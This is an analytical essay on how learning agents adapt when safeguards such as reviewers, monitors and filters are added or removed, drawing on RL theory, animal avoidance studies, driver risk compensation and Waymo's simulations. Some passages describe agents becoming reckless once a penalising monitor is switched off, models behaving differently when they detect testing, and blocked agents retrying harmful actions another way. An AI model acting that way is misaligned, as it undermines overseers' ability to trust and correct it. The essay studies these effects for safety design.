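The evidence so far shows that having a world model doesn't ensure that an agent adapts. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove something close to the converse: an agent that does nearly as well as possible under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model, which describes which variables influence which and how strongly. If the agent always chooses optimally, the model is exact.

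The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose an observer knows the rewards in the command example but not the share $f$ of jobs with a hidden fault that makes the risky command fail. Nobody reviews the command. The observer removes the fault in a randomly chosen share $q$ of jobs, tells the agent the value of $q$, and watches which command it chooses. An optimal agent switches from the safe to the risky command when

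$$10q + (1-q)(10 - 100f) = 6$$

If the agent switches at $q = 0.6$, then the fault rate $f$ must be 0.1. To switch at the right point for every value of $f$, the agent must have information equivalent to the fault rate. With enough changes of this kind, an observer can recover the rest of the causal model too.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The changes must include interventions on each relevant variable and random mixtures of those interventions, and no single decision can be best under all the changes. The agent's decision can affect its reward but not the other variables that determine the reward. This last assumption fits a single choice about whether to run a command on a system that may have a fault, but not a long task in which each command changes the system for the next one. The theorem also takes the agent's response to each change as given, so it doesn't explain how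 an agent would notice that a reviewer had left.

Marschak's maxim implies that an agent needs to know much less if it has to cope with only one kind of change. If only the catch rate varies and the agent can observe it, developers could train the agent under many catch rates until it runs the risky command only when the catch rate is above about 61%. But if the failure rate then rose to 20%, the correct threshold would be about 82%.

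## Does the agent's behaviour change too, and is that good or bad?

An agent that knows the reviewer's catch rate can stop running the risky command as soon as the rate falls too low, which limits the damage when a reviewer leaves. But adapting can do harm when a company switches off a monitor, because an agent that was careful only because of the monitor's penalties will stop being careful. Whether developers should want an agent to adapt therefore depends on how the safeguard worked.

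### Two parts of a change in value

Write $W_{\text{old}}(\pi)$ and $W_{\text{new}}(\pi)$ for the value of policy $\pi$ before and after a regime change. If the agent moves from policy $\pi$ to policy $\pi'$, the total change in value is

$$W_{\text{new}}(\pi') - W_{\text{old}}(\pi) = \big[W_{\text{new}}(\pi) - W_{\text{old}}(\pi)\big] + \big[W_{\text{new}}(\pi') - W_{\text{new}}(\pi)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect on an agent that keeps its old policy. The second is the gain or loss from choosing a new policy. The table applies this to the reviewed command, assuming the agent always switches to the better choice.

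| Change | Choice before and after | Effect on the old choice | Gain from switching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer leaves | Risky, then safe | −9.31 | 6.00 | −3.31 |
| Catch rate falls from 95% to 50% | Risky, then safe | −4.41 | 1.10 | −3.31 |
| Catch rate falls from 95% to 70% | Risky throughout | −2.45 | 0 | −2.45 |
| Reviewer with a 95% catch rate arrives | Safe, then risky | 0 | 3.31 | 3.31 |

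An agent that responds correctly never loses more than 3.31 per job, because it can always fall back on the safe command, while one that doesn't respond can lose up to 9.31. When a reviewer arrives, the agent benefits from her work only if it switches away from the safe command.

If the agent values both policies correctly, the gain from switching can't be negative, since the agent could keep the old policy. This holds only for the score the agent maximises. If that score leaves out some of the harm, a switch that raises it can still make things worse.

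The agent loses 3.31 on each job where it uses the safe command while the reviewer is still there, and 6 on each job where it runs the risky command after she has left. It should therefore switch to the safe command once it thinks the probability that she has left is above $3.31/9.31$, or about 36%.

### Animals that keep avoiding a shock

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied learners that fail to respond to a change. *Avoidance learning*, a review of the field, describes an experiment that Richard Solomon and colleagues published in 1953. They trained dogs to jump over a barrier when a buzzer sounded to avoid a shock. They then switched off the shock permanently and kept sounding the buzzer, a procedure that normally reduces fear. The dogs went on jumping long afterwards.

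Solomon (1964), in *Punishment*, reports that many dogs began to avoid the shock reliably after only 5 to 15 training trials. In another experiment, where dogs had to lift a paw instead, they needed about 200 to 600 trials. Of these two responses, the one that dogs learned faster also took longer to disappear.

An animal that always jumps in time can't discover that the shock has stopped. A critic and a policy that learn together can keep an agent jumping for the same reason. Suppose a shock is worth −10 and the effort of jumping −1. After several shocks, the critic values the moment of the warning at −10, so a jump has an advantage of $-1-(-10) = 9$ and the policy learns to jump. Once the agent always jumps, the critic's estimate rises to −1 and the advantage of jumping falls to 0. The critic no longer predicts a shock, but no update makes the policy jump less. If the shock has stopped,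 staying put would have an advantage of 1, but the agent can learn this only by staying put.

Most animals do eventually stop avoiding a danger that has gone. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* presents data on rodents that had received shocks about 10 seconds after a light came on. The experimenters then switched off the shocks and, at the same time, let the rodents jump to safety. Over the next 20 trials the rodents jumped sooner and sooner, learning to avoid a shock that no longer came. After about 270 trials, they were waiting past the time when the shock used to arrive.

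Lack of experience with the new conditions only partly explains why an old habit persists. *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning Increase Vulnerability* describes WKY rats, an inhibited strain that avoids shocks almost perfectly. By the end of a session without shocks, these rats had largely stopped avoiding, but they avoided again on the first trial of the next session.

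The length of training may also matter. In *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model*, rats learned to escape shocks by climbing onto a platform. The researchers then blocked the platform for four days and played the warning tone without shocks. Rats with 20 days of training stayed more fearful than rats with 8 days, and later avoided more persistently. But avoidance alone doesn't seem to make fear harder to unlearn. In the three experiments in *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats*, rats that had learned to avoid shocks lost their fear about as well as the control animals.

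Switching off a shock removes a danger, as the arrival of a reviewer does for the agent. The dogs' estimate of the danger was out of date, but it would have protected them if the shock had returned. Likewise, an agent that learned without a reviewer and keeps using the safe command after one arrives is too cautious while the reviewer is there, but loses nothing if she leaves.

Stale caution can also be very harmful when the safe alternative disappears. Solomon mentions preliminary observations of puppies that his laboratory punished for eating horsemeat and rewarded for eating pellets. When they later had only horsemeat, they starved to death. He argues that punishment has lasting effects when the animal has a rewarded alternative, as the puppies did during training. Without one, a hungry animal has to take the risk and may find out that the danger has passed. The coding agent has a rewarded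 alternative in the safe command, so it has little reason to try the risky one again.

Penalising stale caution may not help, at least at first. Solomon reports that if experimenters punish an avoidance response with the same stimulus they used to teach it, the response usually becomes stronger before it weakens, if it weakens at all. In a 1961 experiment by Merrill Carlsmith, rats that had learned to run from a shock stopped running sooner when they were punished for it with a loud horn than with another shock, possibly because a shock during running looks like proof that the old danger is still there.

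### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain remarked that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, nor on a cold one. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) named the hot stove effect after this remark. They explain that people and organisations often seem averse to risk and change because ordinary learning restricts what they find out. Observers usually attribute this behaviour to character or culture.

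The effect arises because a learner that overestimates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake, while one that underestimates it stops choosing it, so the mistake remains. In the reviewed-command example, suppose the agent moves its estimate 10% of the way towards each new result and always picks the command with the higher estimate. One missed failure, worth −90, lowers its estimate for the risky command from about 9.8 to about −0.2. The agent then switches permanently to the safe command, although the risky one is still worth 9.31. With the reviewer present, only one job in 200 has a missed failure, but about 63% of such agents will have had one within 200 jobs, and about 92% within 500.

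This can happen even if the learner only chooses an option less often, rather than abandoning it, when its estimated value is lower. Denrell extends the theory to this case in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. Suppose a first result is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 too low. The learner tries the option nine more times after a high result, but only once more after a low one. If the later results are accurate, averaging all of them leaves an error of +1 in the first case and −5 in the second. The average error across the two cases is −2, even though the first result was unbiased.

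Value estimates that are too low can persist indefinitely after a safeguard is added, because the agent avoids the actions that would correct them. If a safeguard is removed, an agent that is still learning will correct estimates that are too high, but it does so by having accidents.

### Risks that a reviewer made cheap

The agent that learned beside a reviewer has the opposite problem from the dogs. In 200 typical jobs, it sees 180 clean runs, 19 failures that the reviewer caught, each with a 2-point penalty, and one that she missed. Almost all its experience suggests that failures are minor. If its training has ended when she leaves, it keeps running the risky command, much as the cars trained with a steering filter drove recklessly without it.

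Once the reviewer is gone, an agent that is still learning will eventually switch, and how many accidents it causes first depends on how strongly it reacts to each result. An agent that moves its estimate by 10% switches after the first unreviewed failure, which happens after ten jobs on average. One that moves it by only 1% causes about four accidents before it switches. While the reviewer is there, however, the slower agent is better, because a failure the reviewer misses lowers its estimate only to about 8.8 and it correctly continues. The developer has to choose between an agent that gives up good options after bad luck and one that is slow to notice real danger.

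Animal experiments suggest that a gradual loss of protection may be especially hard to learn from. Solomon reports that a punishment works less well when experimenters increase it slowly than when they start at full strength. Animals used to receiving shocks with food may even persist longer in the same behaviour when later shocked for it. If an agent shared this trait, mild penalties for caught failures could make it less sensitive to serious ones. Standard value learning doesn't have this trait, because the size of an update depends on the gap between the result and the estimate, however familiar the penalty is.

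### Drivers and safety rules

When people respond to a safeguard by taking more risks, economists call it risk compensation, or offsetting behaviour. Lave and Weber proposed the idea in 1970, and Sam Peltzman tested it in 1975 on the car safety rules that the United States had introduced in the 1960s. The required features included seat belts for all occupants, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and energy-absorbing steering columns (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Peltzman concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). In his account, drivers have a demand for risk, and any lives saved inside cars were offset by more deaths among people outside them.

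Suppose 80 occupants and 20 pedestrians die each year, and new rules require safety features that make each crash 20% less deadly for occupants. If driving stays the same, total deaths fall from 100 to 84. If drivers feel safer and crash 10% more often, the total is about 92. Crashes would have to rise by about 19% for the rules to save nobody overall, and about 76 occupants and 24 pedestrians would then die. Engineers who test cars with dummies measure only the effect with unchanged driving.

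Drivers may still consider themselves better off, since they arrive sooner and are less likely to die in any given crash. Pedestrians suffer some of the harm and have no say in how fast the drivers go.

Later studies disagree about how much offsetting occurs. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cites other research in which seat belts and federal design standards substantially reduced occupants' deaths in crashes. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found that the rules had saved many lives, with little or no offsetting. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) did find some offsetting, but much less than the direct benefit of the devices. *Buckle up or slow down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1993)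 estimated a larger offsetting effect and predicted that requiring restraints while relaxing speed limits would reduce deaths only modestly, though its estimates were imprecise.

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, note that most earlier tests found that drivers offset some of the benefit of safety measures, but that these tests used aggregate data. Such data also reflect changes in traffic, incomes and who drives. Their study used data on individual drivers and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, which suggests that drivers used the extra safety to travel faster.

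The clearest case of full offsetting comes from motor racing. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that the safety changes made between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Drivers responded more to changes that made accidents less likely to be fatal. Racing drivers gain a lot from speed and know their cars well, so they probably respond more than commuters do. For ordinary drivers, the evidence favours some offsetting but doesn't establish Peltzman's conclusion that offsetting cancelled the whole benefit.

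An agent can more than offset a safeguard by taking more risk, so that more failures get through than before. Suppose an agent has always used the safe command, and the company adds a reviewer that catches 95% of failures. If the agent responds by switching to the risky command, missed failures rise from 0 to 5 per 1,000 jobs. The switch is still worthwhile if each missed failure really causes a loss of 100, because the company gains 3.31 per job after subtracting those losses. But if the true loss is more than about 762 and the agent's score still counts it as 100, the company would have been better off with an agent that ignored the reviewer and kept using the safe command.

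### When should an agent respond?

The case for an agent changing its behaviour when a safeguard is removed is strongest if that safeguard prevented or repaired harm, because the same command does more damage without it.

A change in behaviour can be harmful when the monitor only deducts points. In the earlier example, switching the monitor off raises the risky command's score from 5.5 to 10, above the safe command's 6. An agent that responds by switching to the risky command gains 4 points per job, while the company loses 6. An agent with a stale estimate would have stayed with the safe command. The Rajasthan nurses also responded harmfully, with absences rising again after officials stopped enforcing the penalties.

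Matching the penalty to the damage doesn't solve this. If the monitor catches 90% of failures and deducts 111 points for each one it catches, the risky command scores about 0 on average, which is its true value to the company. But the command scores 10 once the monitor is off.

Language models often recognise when they are being tested and occasionally act differently as a result, according to *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which Hsu and Arnesen (2026) wrote for OpenAI. Anthropic asks Claude, in its constitution for the model, to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested or observed (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

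An agent can behave consistently and still be more careful after a backup fails. It can respond to changes in the effects of its actions while ignoring changes in who will find out about them. Such an agent is hard to train from scores, because losing a reviewer and losing a monitor both appear to it as a change in average reward.

Continued training can therefore help or harm, depending on whether failures still lower the agent's score. If the reviewer leaves and every failure now takes 100 points off the score, further training teaches the agent to use the safe command. But if the monitor is off and failures no longer affect the score, the agent will learn to use the risky command, so the company would do better to stop training while the agent's old estimate is still higher for the safe one.

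## How can dependence on a safeguard be measured and reduced?

A company that plans to withdraw a safeguard needs to know how wrong its value estimates may become. It can calculate an upper limit on the error if it knows how much the withdrawal changes the dynamics. For a closer estimate of the error, it needs evidence of what happens when the safeguard doesn't act, which ordinary records often lack.

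### How large can the error be?

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002, limits how far the value of one policy can differ between two environments with similar dynamics. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. Let $P(s' \mid s)$ and $\hat P(s' \mid s)$ be the chances of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ under the policy in the two environments. The lemma measures their difference in the $L_1$ norm, which adds up the absolute changes over all next states. Suppose that for every $s$

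$$\sum_{s'} \big|P(s' \mid s) - \hat P(s' \mid s)\big| \le \epsilon_T$$

If the rewards are the same in both environments, then

$$\big|V^{\pi}(s) - \hat V^{\pi}(s)\big| \le \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

If the expected rewards can also differ by up to $\epsilon_R$ per step, the limit grows by $\epsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$.

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, so its value is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. The company then withdraws a backup, and each step now carries a 1% chance of a permanent failure, after which the agent earns nothing. The value falls to

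$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.99} \approx 50.25$$

The old estimate is now about twice the true value, although 99 steps in 100 go as before. The $L_1$ norm counts the 1% twice, once for the outcome that loses the probability and once for the outcome that gains it, so $\epsilon_T = 0.02$. The lemma then gives an upper limit of 99 on the error, which is actually 49.75. With a 5% chance of failure the limit would be 495, which is useless because no value here can exceed 100.

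Lobel and Parr found the reason for this. The usual proof lets the two environments drift apart by the same amount at every step without end, but they can't become more than completely different. After $t$ steps they still share at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$ of their probability, and with equal rewards this gives

$$\big|V^{\pi}(s) - \hat V^{\pi}(s)\big| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

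For the lost backup, the new limit is 49.75, which is exactly the error. Lobel and Parr prove that no smaller limit can hold in general, using an example of the same kind, with a small constant chance of permanent failure.

Both limits apply to an agent that keeps its policy. If that policy was the best one for the old environment, it can fall short of the best policy for the new environment by up to twice the limit.

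The same reasoning works for a single decision. When the reviewer leaves, 9.5% of the probability for the risky command moves from caught failures to missed ones. The outcomes range from −90 to 10, so the error can't exceed $0.095 \times 100 = 9.5$. The actual error is 9.31. A company can therefore get a useful limit on the error from how often the safeguard changes the outcome and the gap between the best and worst outcomes.

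For long tasks, the lemma uses the state where the safeguard matters most, even if the agent hardly ever reaches it. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version that averages the change over the states and actions the policy visits in one of the two environments. The company can choose the old environment, for which it has records, but it still has to find out what would happen in those states without the safeguard.

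### Estimating one rule's results from another's records

*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) describes two basic methods of off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would perform using data recorded under an old one. One gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would take more often than the old one did. The other fits a model to the recorded outcomes and uses it to predict the missing ones.

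To apply the first method to a reviewer who blocks commands before they run, treat her decisions as part of the old policy. Without her, every command runs. Let $q(x_i)$ be the share of commands like $x_i$ that she allows, and $y_i$ the result of a command that ran. If the agent proposed $n$ commands, the estimated average without her is

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i\,\text{ran}} \frac{y_i}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose she allows 950 of 1,000 commands without question, and their average reward is 8. The other 50 look suspicious, and she lets only one of them run, so it gets a weight of 50. If its reward is 10, the estimate is 8.1, and if its reward is −90, the estimate is 3.1. Statisticians detect this reliance on one command by calculating an effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 290, although 951 commands ran.

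If she blocks all 50, then $q = 0$ and the formula divides by zero. The second method still gives a number, but only by assuming that blocked commands follow the same pattern as the ones that ran. *DOLCE* (2025) points out that the data contain no information about rewards in the missing region. Analysts often drop such cases to stabilise the estimate, but it then measures only how well the agent does on commands nobody would have blocked.

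Trying an action only rarely may not be enough either. In a simulation in *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025), every method tested performed worse as overlap weakened.

Even good overlap doesn't help if the records leave out something that influenced the decision, as they may have for the asthma patients. If the reviewer allowed that one suspicious command because a colleague had told her it was harmless, weighting it by 50 makes the other 49 look harmless too.

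### What the records can establish without overlap

When overlap fails, an analyst can still calculate the best and worst averages that fit the records. Suppose a reviewer blocks 5% of commands, the rest average 8, and each blocked command would have paid between −100 and 10. If the agent's behaviour doesn't change after she leaves, its average lies between

$$0.95 \times 8 + 0.05 \times (-100) = 2.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.95 \times 8 + 0.05 \times 10 = 8.1$$

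Economists call these Manski bounds, after Charles Manski. Always using the safe command yields 6, so these records aren't enough to determine whether the agent should change its behaviour when the reviewer leaves. A million more commands reviewed in the same way would make the figure of 8 more precise, but the interval would still be 5.5 wide, because its width is the share of commands that were blocked times the range of their possible results.

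A small share of missing results can leave the most important comparisons undecided. *Decided or Open?* (2026) examines tests of programs that repair software bugs, in which 3.9% of the candidate repairs had no verdict. The existing verdicts were enough to settle 12 of 16 comparisons between one program and its rivals, but not the four with its closest competitors. Counting repairs without a verdict as wrong, as researchers usually do, would have put the program ahead by 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points in three of those four comparisons and level in the other.

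Khan and colleagues narrow the bounds by assuming that similar cases have similar average results. The averages of two cases a distance $d$ apart may differ by at most $L \times d$, where the analyst chooses $L$. Suppose every blocked command is at distance 2 from commands that ran and had an average result of 4. With $L = 10$, the blocked commands average at least $4 - 20 = -16$, which raises the lower bound from 2.6 to 6.8. The agent then does better than the safe command even in the worst case.

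That conclusion holds for any $L$ up to 18. Khan and colleagues recommend this kind of check, and in two partly simulated applications their bounds were valid and narrower than bounds computed without the assumption. But records can't confirm the assumption for commands that never ran. It is least plausible where engineers have placed a filter to stop a sudden disaster, because a command that deletes one folder may look almost the same as one that deletes the whole disk.

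### Simulating the drive without the operator

Waymo faced this problem when it tested self-driving cars with trained operators who could take over, because crashes that the operators prevented don't appear in the records. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) estimated what would have happened if the operators had not intervened.

They started each simulation from the car's recorded position, speed and sensor readings just before a takeover, and ran the same version of the driving software for a few more seconds. If the simulated car's path crossed the recorded path of another road user, they also simulated how that person would have reacted. For example, a driver behind a braking car would probably have braked too.

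The data cover 6.1 million miles driven with operators and 65,000 driven without them. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in simulation. The cars had 18 actual contacts, and the simulations added 29.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, such as a car turning across another's path | 1 | 14 |
| All other types | 3 | 13 |

The actual contacts alone suggest that the main danger is a car running into the back of the Waymo. Operators can do little about that, but they prevented nearly all the angled collisions. The records therefore understated how many contacts would happen without an operator and were misleading about which kind would become common.

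Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive". Their model gives each road user a single reaction, whereas real people vary. *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, 2023) reports that Waymo's cars had 20 contacts in their first million miles without an operator, none with a reported injury. That is more per mile than the simulations suggest, but Waymo had changed its software and was also operating in California by then, so the comparison doesn't test the simulation method. Favaro and colleagues expect a company to rely less on simulation as it collects real driverless miles, and Waymo had 170.7 million by December 2025.

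A coding agent is harder to simulate because its mistakes may take days to cause harm. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) splits a simulator's value error into two parts. The simulator may give the wrong reward in a situation that really occurs, for example by assigning the wrong penalty to a lost file. It may also lead the agent into the wrong mix of situations, and this second error can grow over many steps. Waymo's simulations lasted only seconds, so it had little time to grow.

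### Keeping a record of blocks

Developers can collect some evidence without switching off the safeguard. For each intervention, they can record the proposed action, the action that ran, the reason for the block and what the agent did next. This takes little effort, but the number of blocks is a poor measure of how much harm a filter prevents.

One refusal by a safeguard can appear in its log as many blocks. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a filter for agents that use software tools, stopped 15,291 tool calls in one set of harmless test tasks. It stopped 61.7% of them because the agent lacked authority or approval, which was expected, since the agent was allowed only to read data. In the medical tasks, the filter refused to let the agent register a patient, and most later calls then failed because the patient didn't exist.

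Some blocks are mistakes. *StepGuard* (2026) examines all 575 errors its filter made on a set of benchmarks. The filter wrongly flagged 307 actions and missed 268 harmful ones. Of the wrong flags, 43.6% were harmless uses of sensitive tools, and in another 25.7% the agent had met something suspicious but handled it safely. If many blocked commands are harmless, an agent may do better without the filter than the lower bound suggests.

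A developer also has to track what the agent does after a block. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) points out that a block can redirect the agent's next steps, so the block alone doesn't show whether the user ends up with what they authorised. A blocked agent might find a safe method or try the same harmful thing another way, and the filter prevents the harm only in the first case.

Another method is to record runs without a filter and calculate what the filter would have blocked. *LEANGUARD* did this with customer-service tasks. Most of the calls its rules would have denied were invalid (312) or came at the wrong time (187). The unfiltered results are known, but the method requires a setting where unfiltered runs do no damage.

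### Running a random sample of blocked actions

The most direct way to narrow the bounds is to run some blocked commands in a sandbox, a sealed copy of the system. Suppose the company in the bounds example picks 100 blocked commands at random and they average −50. The estimate for the agent without its reviewer is then $7.6 + 0.05 \times (-50) = 5.1$. Results between −100 and 10 can't have a standard deviation much above 55, so the standard error of the sample average is at most about 5.5, and 5% of that is 0.28. The company can be fairly confident that the true value is within about 0.55 of 5.1, and so below the safe command's value of 6, which it couldn't have established from even a million ordinary records.

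The sample of blocked commands that engineers test has to be random. If they test only the commands that look harmless, they repeat the original problem. Doctors call this verification bias, which arises when only patients who already seem ill get the definitive test.

Guessing the missing results with a model is cheaper but less useful. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, 2024) studied lenders, who only learn whether an applicant will repay if they grant the loan. Adding guessed results for rejected applicants to the training data improved credit models only modestly. Correcting the models' evaluation for the missing applicants helped more. Using the corrected evaluation to decide how many loans to grant raised profit by about 8%.

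A sandbox test can also be wrong if the command would affect people or systems outside the sandbox. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) has a similar limitation. It tracks the market after a trading program rejects a trade, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as what would have happened if the trade had gone ahead. Where no test is possible, experts can estimate the result. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for patients after cardiac arrest, when treatment decisions hide whether they would have recovered. It evaluates these cases separately because the experts' answers are informed guesses.

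### Telling the value function which regime applies

A developer who has data from more than one regime can make the regime an input to the value function. For the reviewed command, the input would be the catch rate $c$, and the values would be $Q(\text{risky}, c) = 9.8c$ and $Q(\text{safe}, c) = 6$. When the reviewer leaves, the developer sets $c = 0$ and gets the correct values without further training.

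Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this idea on simulated robots with a limit on how much harm they may cause per run, such as leaving a safe area. Their value function separates the action from the limit $\epsilon$:

$$Q(s,a \mid \epsilon) = \psi(s,a)^{\top} z(\epsilon)$$

Here $\psi$ is a list of numbers that describes the state and action, and $z$ is a list that depends only on the limit. The reviewed command has the same form, with $\psi = (0,\, 9.8)$ for the risky command, $\psi = (6,\, 0)$ for the safe one and $z = (1,\, c)$.

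The robots gathered data under limits of 20, 40 and 60, and Yao and colleagues then tested them under 13 limits from 10 to 70. The table gives the average amount by which the robots exceeded the limit. The last two columns show results for standard algorithms that received the limit as an extra number in the state.

| Task | Full method | Without the separate lists | Limit added to the state, SAC | Limit added to the state, DDPG |
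|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| Car, circle | 1.6 | 6.4 | 12.2 | 14.5 |
| Drone, circle | 0.3 | 8.7 | 13.2 | 19.6 |
| Drone, run | 0.2 | 3.3 | 8.7 | 11.3 |
| Four-legged robot, run | 3.1 | 10.7 | 8.5 | 23.7 |

Supplying the limit was not enough to make the standard algorithms respect it. The full method did much better but needs more computing power. It also addresses a slightly different question, because the limit set how careful the robots had to be and didn't change the effects of their actions.

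*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in agents that learn from fixed data and receive a target amount of harm as an input. Depending on the task, the agents exceeded the target, stayed far below it, or exceeded some targets and stayed far below others. *GAS* (2026) reports that the same older method broke tight limits and was too cautious under loose ones, while its own agents adapted across the range of limits.

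An agent could instead infer the regime from recent events. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) trained a world model on grid worlds with different mechanisms, one at a time, then tested it on new pairs of mechanisms without further training. Its accuracy rose from 31.6% with no recent observations to 69.3% with 256. But when the new mechanism was a gate that should have blocked horizontal movement, the model often predicted that the agent would pass through it. Recent observations improved the model's overall accuracy in that world but reduced its accuracy where the gate acted. A model may therefore fail to recognise an unfamiliar shield even when recent observations improve its overall accuracy.

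If a monitor only deducts points, the developer can include the monitor's on/off status in the inputs to a value function used for forecasting, but withhold it from the policy so that the agent can't exploit that information.

### Training under varied regimes

Developers can also vary the regime during training without telling the agent which one applies, a method that roboticists call domain randomisation. It works well when one policy suits every regime, but can lower the average reward when the best policy depends on the regime. If the catch rate varies evenly between 0 and 1, the risky command yields 4.9 on average, so the agent learns to use the safe one, which always yields 6. An agent that knows the catch rate can choose the better command each time and averages about 6.74.

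*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference in simulated control tasks. In some tasks, only physical quantities such as gravity or friction varied, and one policy could handle every setting. In others, a hidden switch could reverse the effect of every motor command or swap the controls, so the right action in one setting was wrong in another. Scores run from 0 to 1.

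| Agent | One policy suits all settings | Settings need different actions |
|---|---|---|
| Varied training, setting unknown | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Setting given as an input | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Setting inferred by the method of Benad and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Removing a reviewer changes which command is better, so it belongs in the second group. Varied training alone would therefore produce a compromise that gives up the benefit of review for the reviewed command.

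Varying a safeguard also does nothing if the agent never meets the difference. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, measure how much better an ideal one-step prediction would become if the hidden setting $\theta$ were known. Let $T_\theta$ be the dynamics under setting $\theta$, and $\bar T$ their average, weighted by how likely each setting is given the current state and action. The measure, which they call predictive headroom, is

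$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s'} T_\theta(s' \mid s,a)\,\log \frac{T_\theta(s' \mid s,a)}{\bar T(s' \mid s,a)}\right]$$

Learning the result of a fair coin toss is worth 0.69 on this scale. In a grid world with a hidden wind, Smirnov and colleagues measured a headroom of 0.87 when they counted all open squares equally, but 0.08 for the states that a randomly moving agent visited. The agent had often drifted to a wall, where the wind had less effect and the agent's position already showed which way it blew. Moving the agent to a random square every two steps raised the headroom to 0.72.

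When the reviewer is present half the time, the headroom is about 0.06 for the risky command and zero for the safe one. If the agent runs the risky command in 1% of jobs, the average headroom is 0.0006, and training under both regimes teaches the agent almost nothing about the reviewer. The measure ignores rewards, so a low figure doesn't mean that the safeguard is unimportant. The risky command's headroom is only about 0.06, but its value is 9.31 under one regime and 0 under the other.

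### Planning for the worst case

If nobody can say which regime will apply, an agent can rank its actions by their worst-case values. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the robust value of a policy as its lowest value over a chosen set of possible dynamics. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the equation that such values satisfy:

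$$Q_{\text{rob}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \inf_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V_{\text{rob}}(s')$$

$\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of possible next-state probabilities. If the developer expects a catch rate between 70% and 95%, the risky command has a robust value of 6.86 and the agent uses it. If the rate might fall to 50%, the robust value is 4.9 and the agent chooses the safe command, which reduces its expected value by 3.31 per job while the catch rate stays at 95%.

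The set of possible dynamics has to describe the safeguard. A common choice is to allow any change up to a fixed size around the estimated dynamics. Suppose up to 5% of the probability for either command may move to the worst outcome, −90. The risky command's robust value is then 4.31, but the safe command's falls from 6 to 1.2 because the set includes disasters that the reviewer played no part in preventing. The agent therefore still picks the risky command. A developer can avoid this mistake by allowing only the catch rate to vary, but this requires knowing which outcomes the reviewer affects.

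### Is it too dangerous to vary a safeguard?

Collecting data under weaker safeguards risks the accidents the safeguards exist to prevent. Even in the successful grid-world experiments, gradually removing a shield allowed some accidents. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy that collects data to satisfy all the safety constraints. It also requires a starting policy that is known to be safe.

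In a live experiment on the reviewed command, results without review would have a standard deviation of 30, so about 100 unreviewed commands would be enough to distinguish a value of 0 from the safe command's 6 at the usual threshold of two standard errors. Those commands would include about ten missed failures and score 931 fewer points in total than reviewed ones. An agent that wrongly kept running the risky command after the reviewer left would lose as much in about 155 jobs. The experiment is therefore worthwhile for a company that expects many more jobs than that, but only if a missed failure does lose about 100 points and the company can survive ten of them.

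Wachi and colleagues reduce the risk by learning a policy from existing data and then, in live use, adjusting only its targets for reward and harm. A statistical model estimates how the targets relate to actual results, and how uncertain that estimate is, so the method can choose targets cautiously. They prove that the agent stays within its safety limit with high probability if the dynamics are nearly deterministic. The proof doesn't cover a safeguard that changes during the process.

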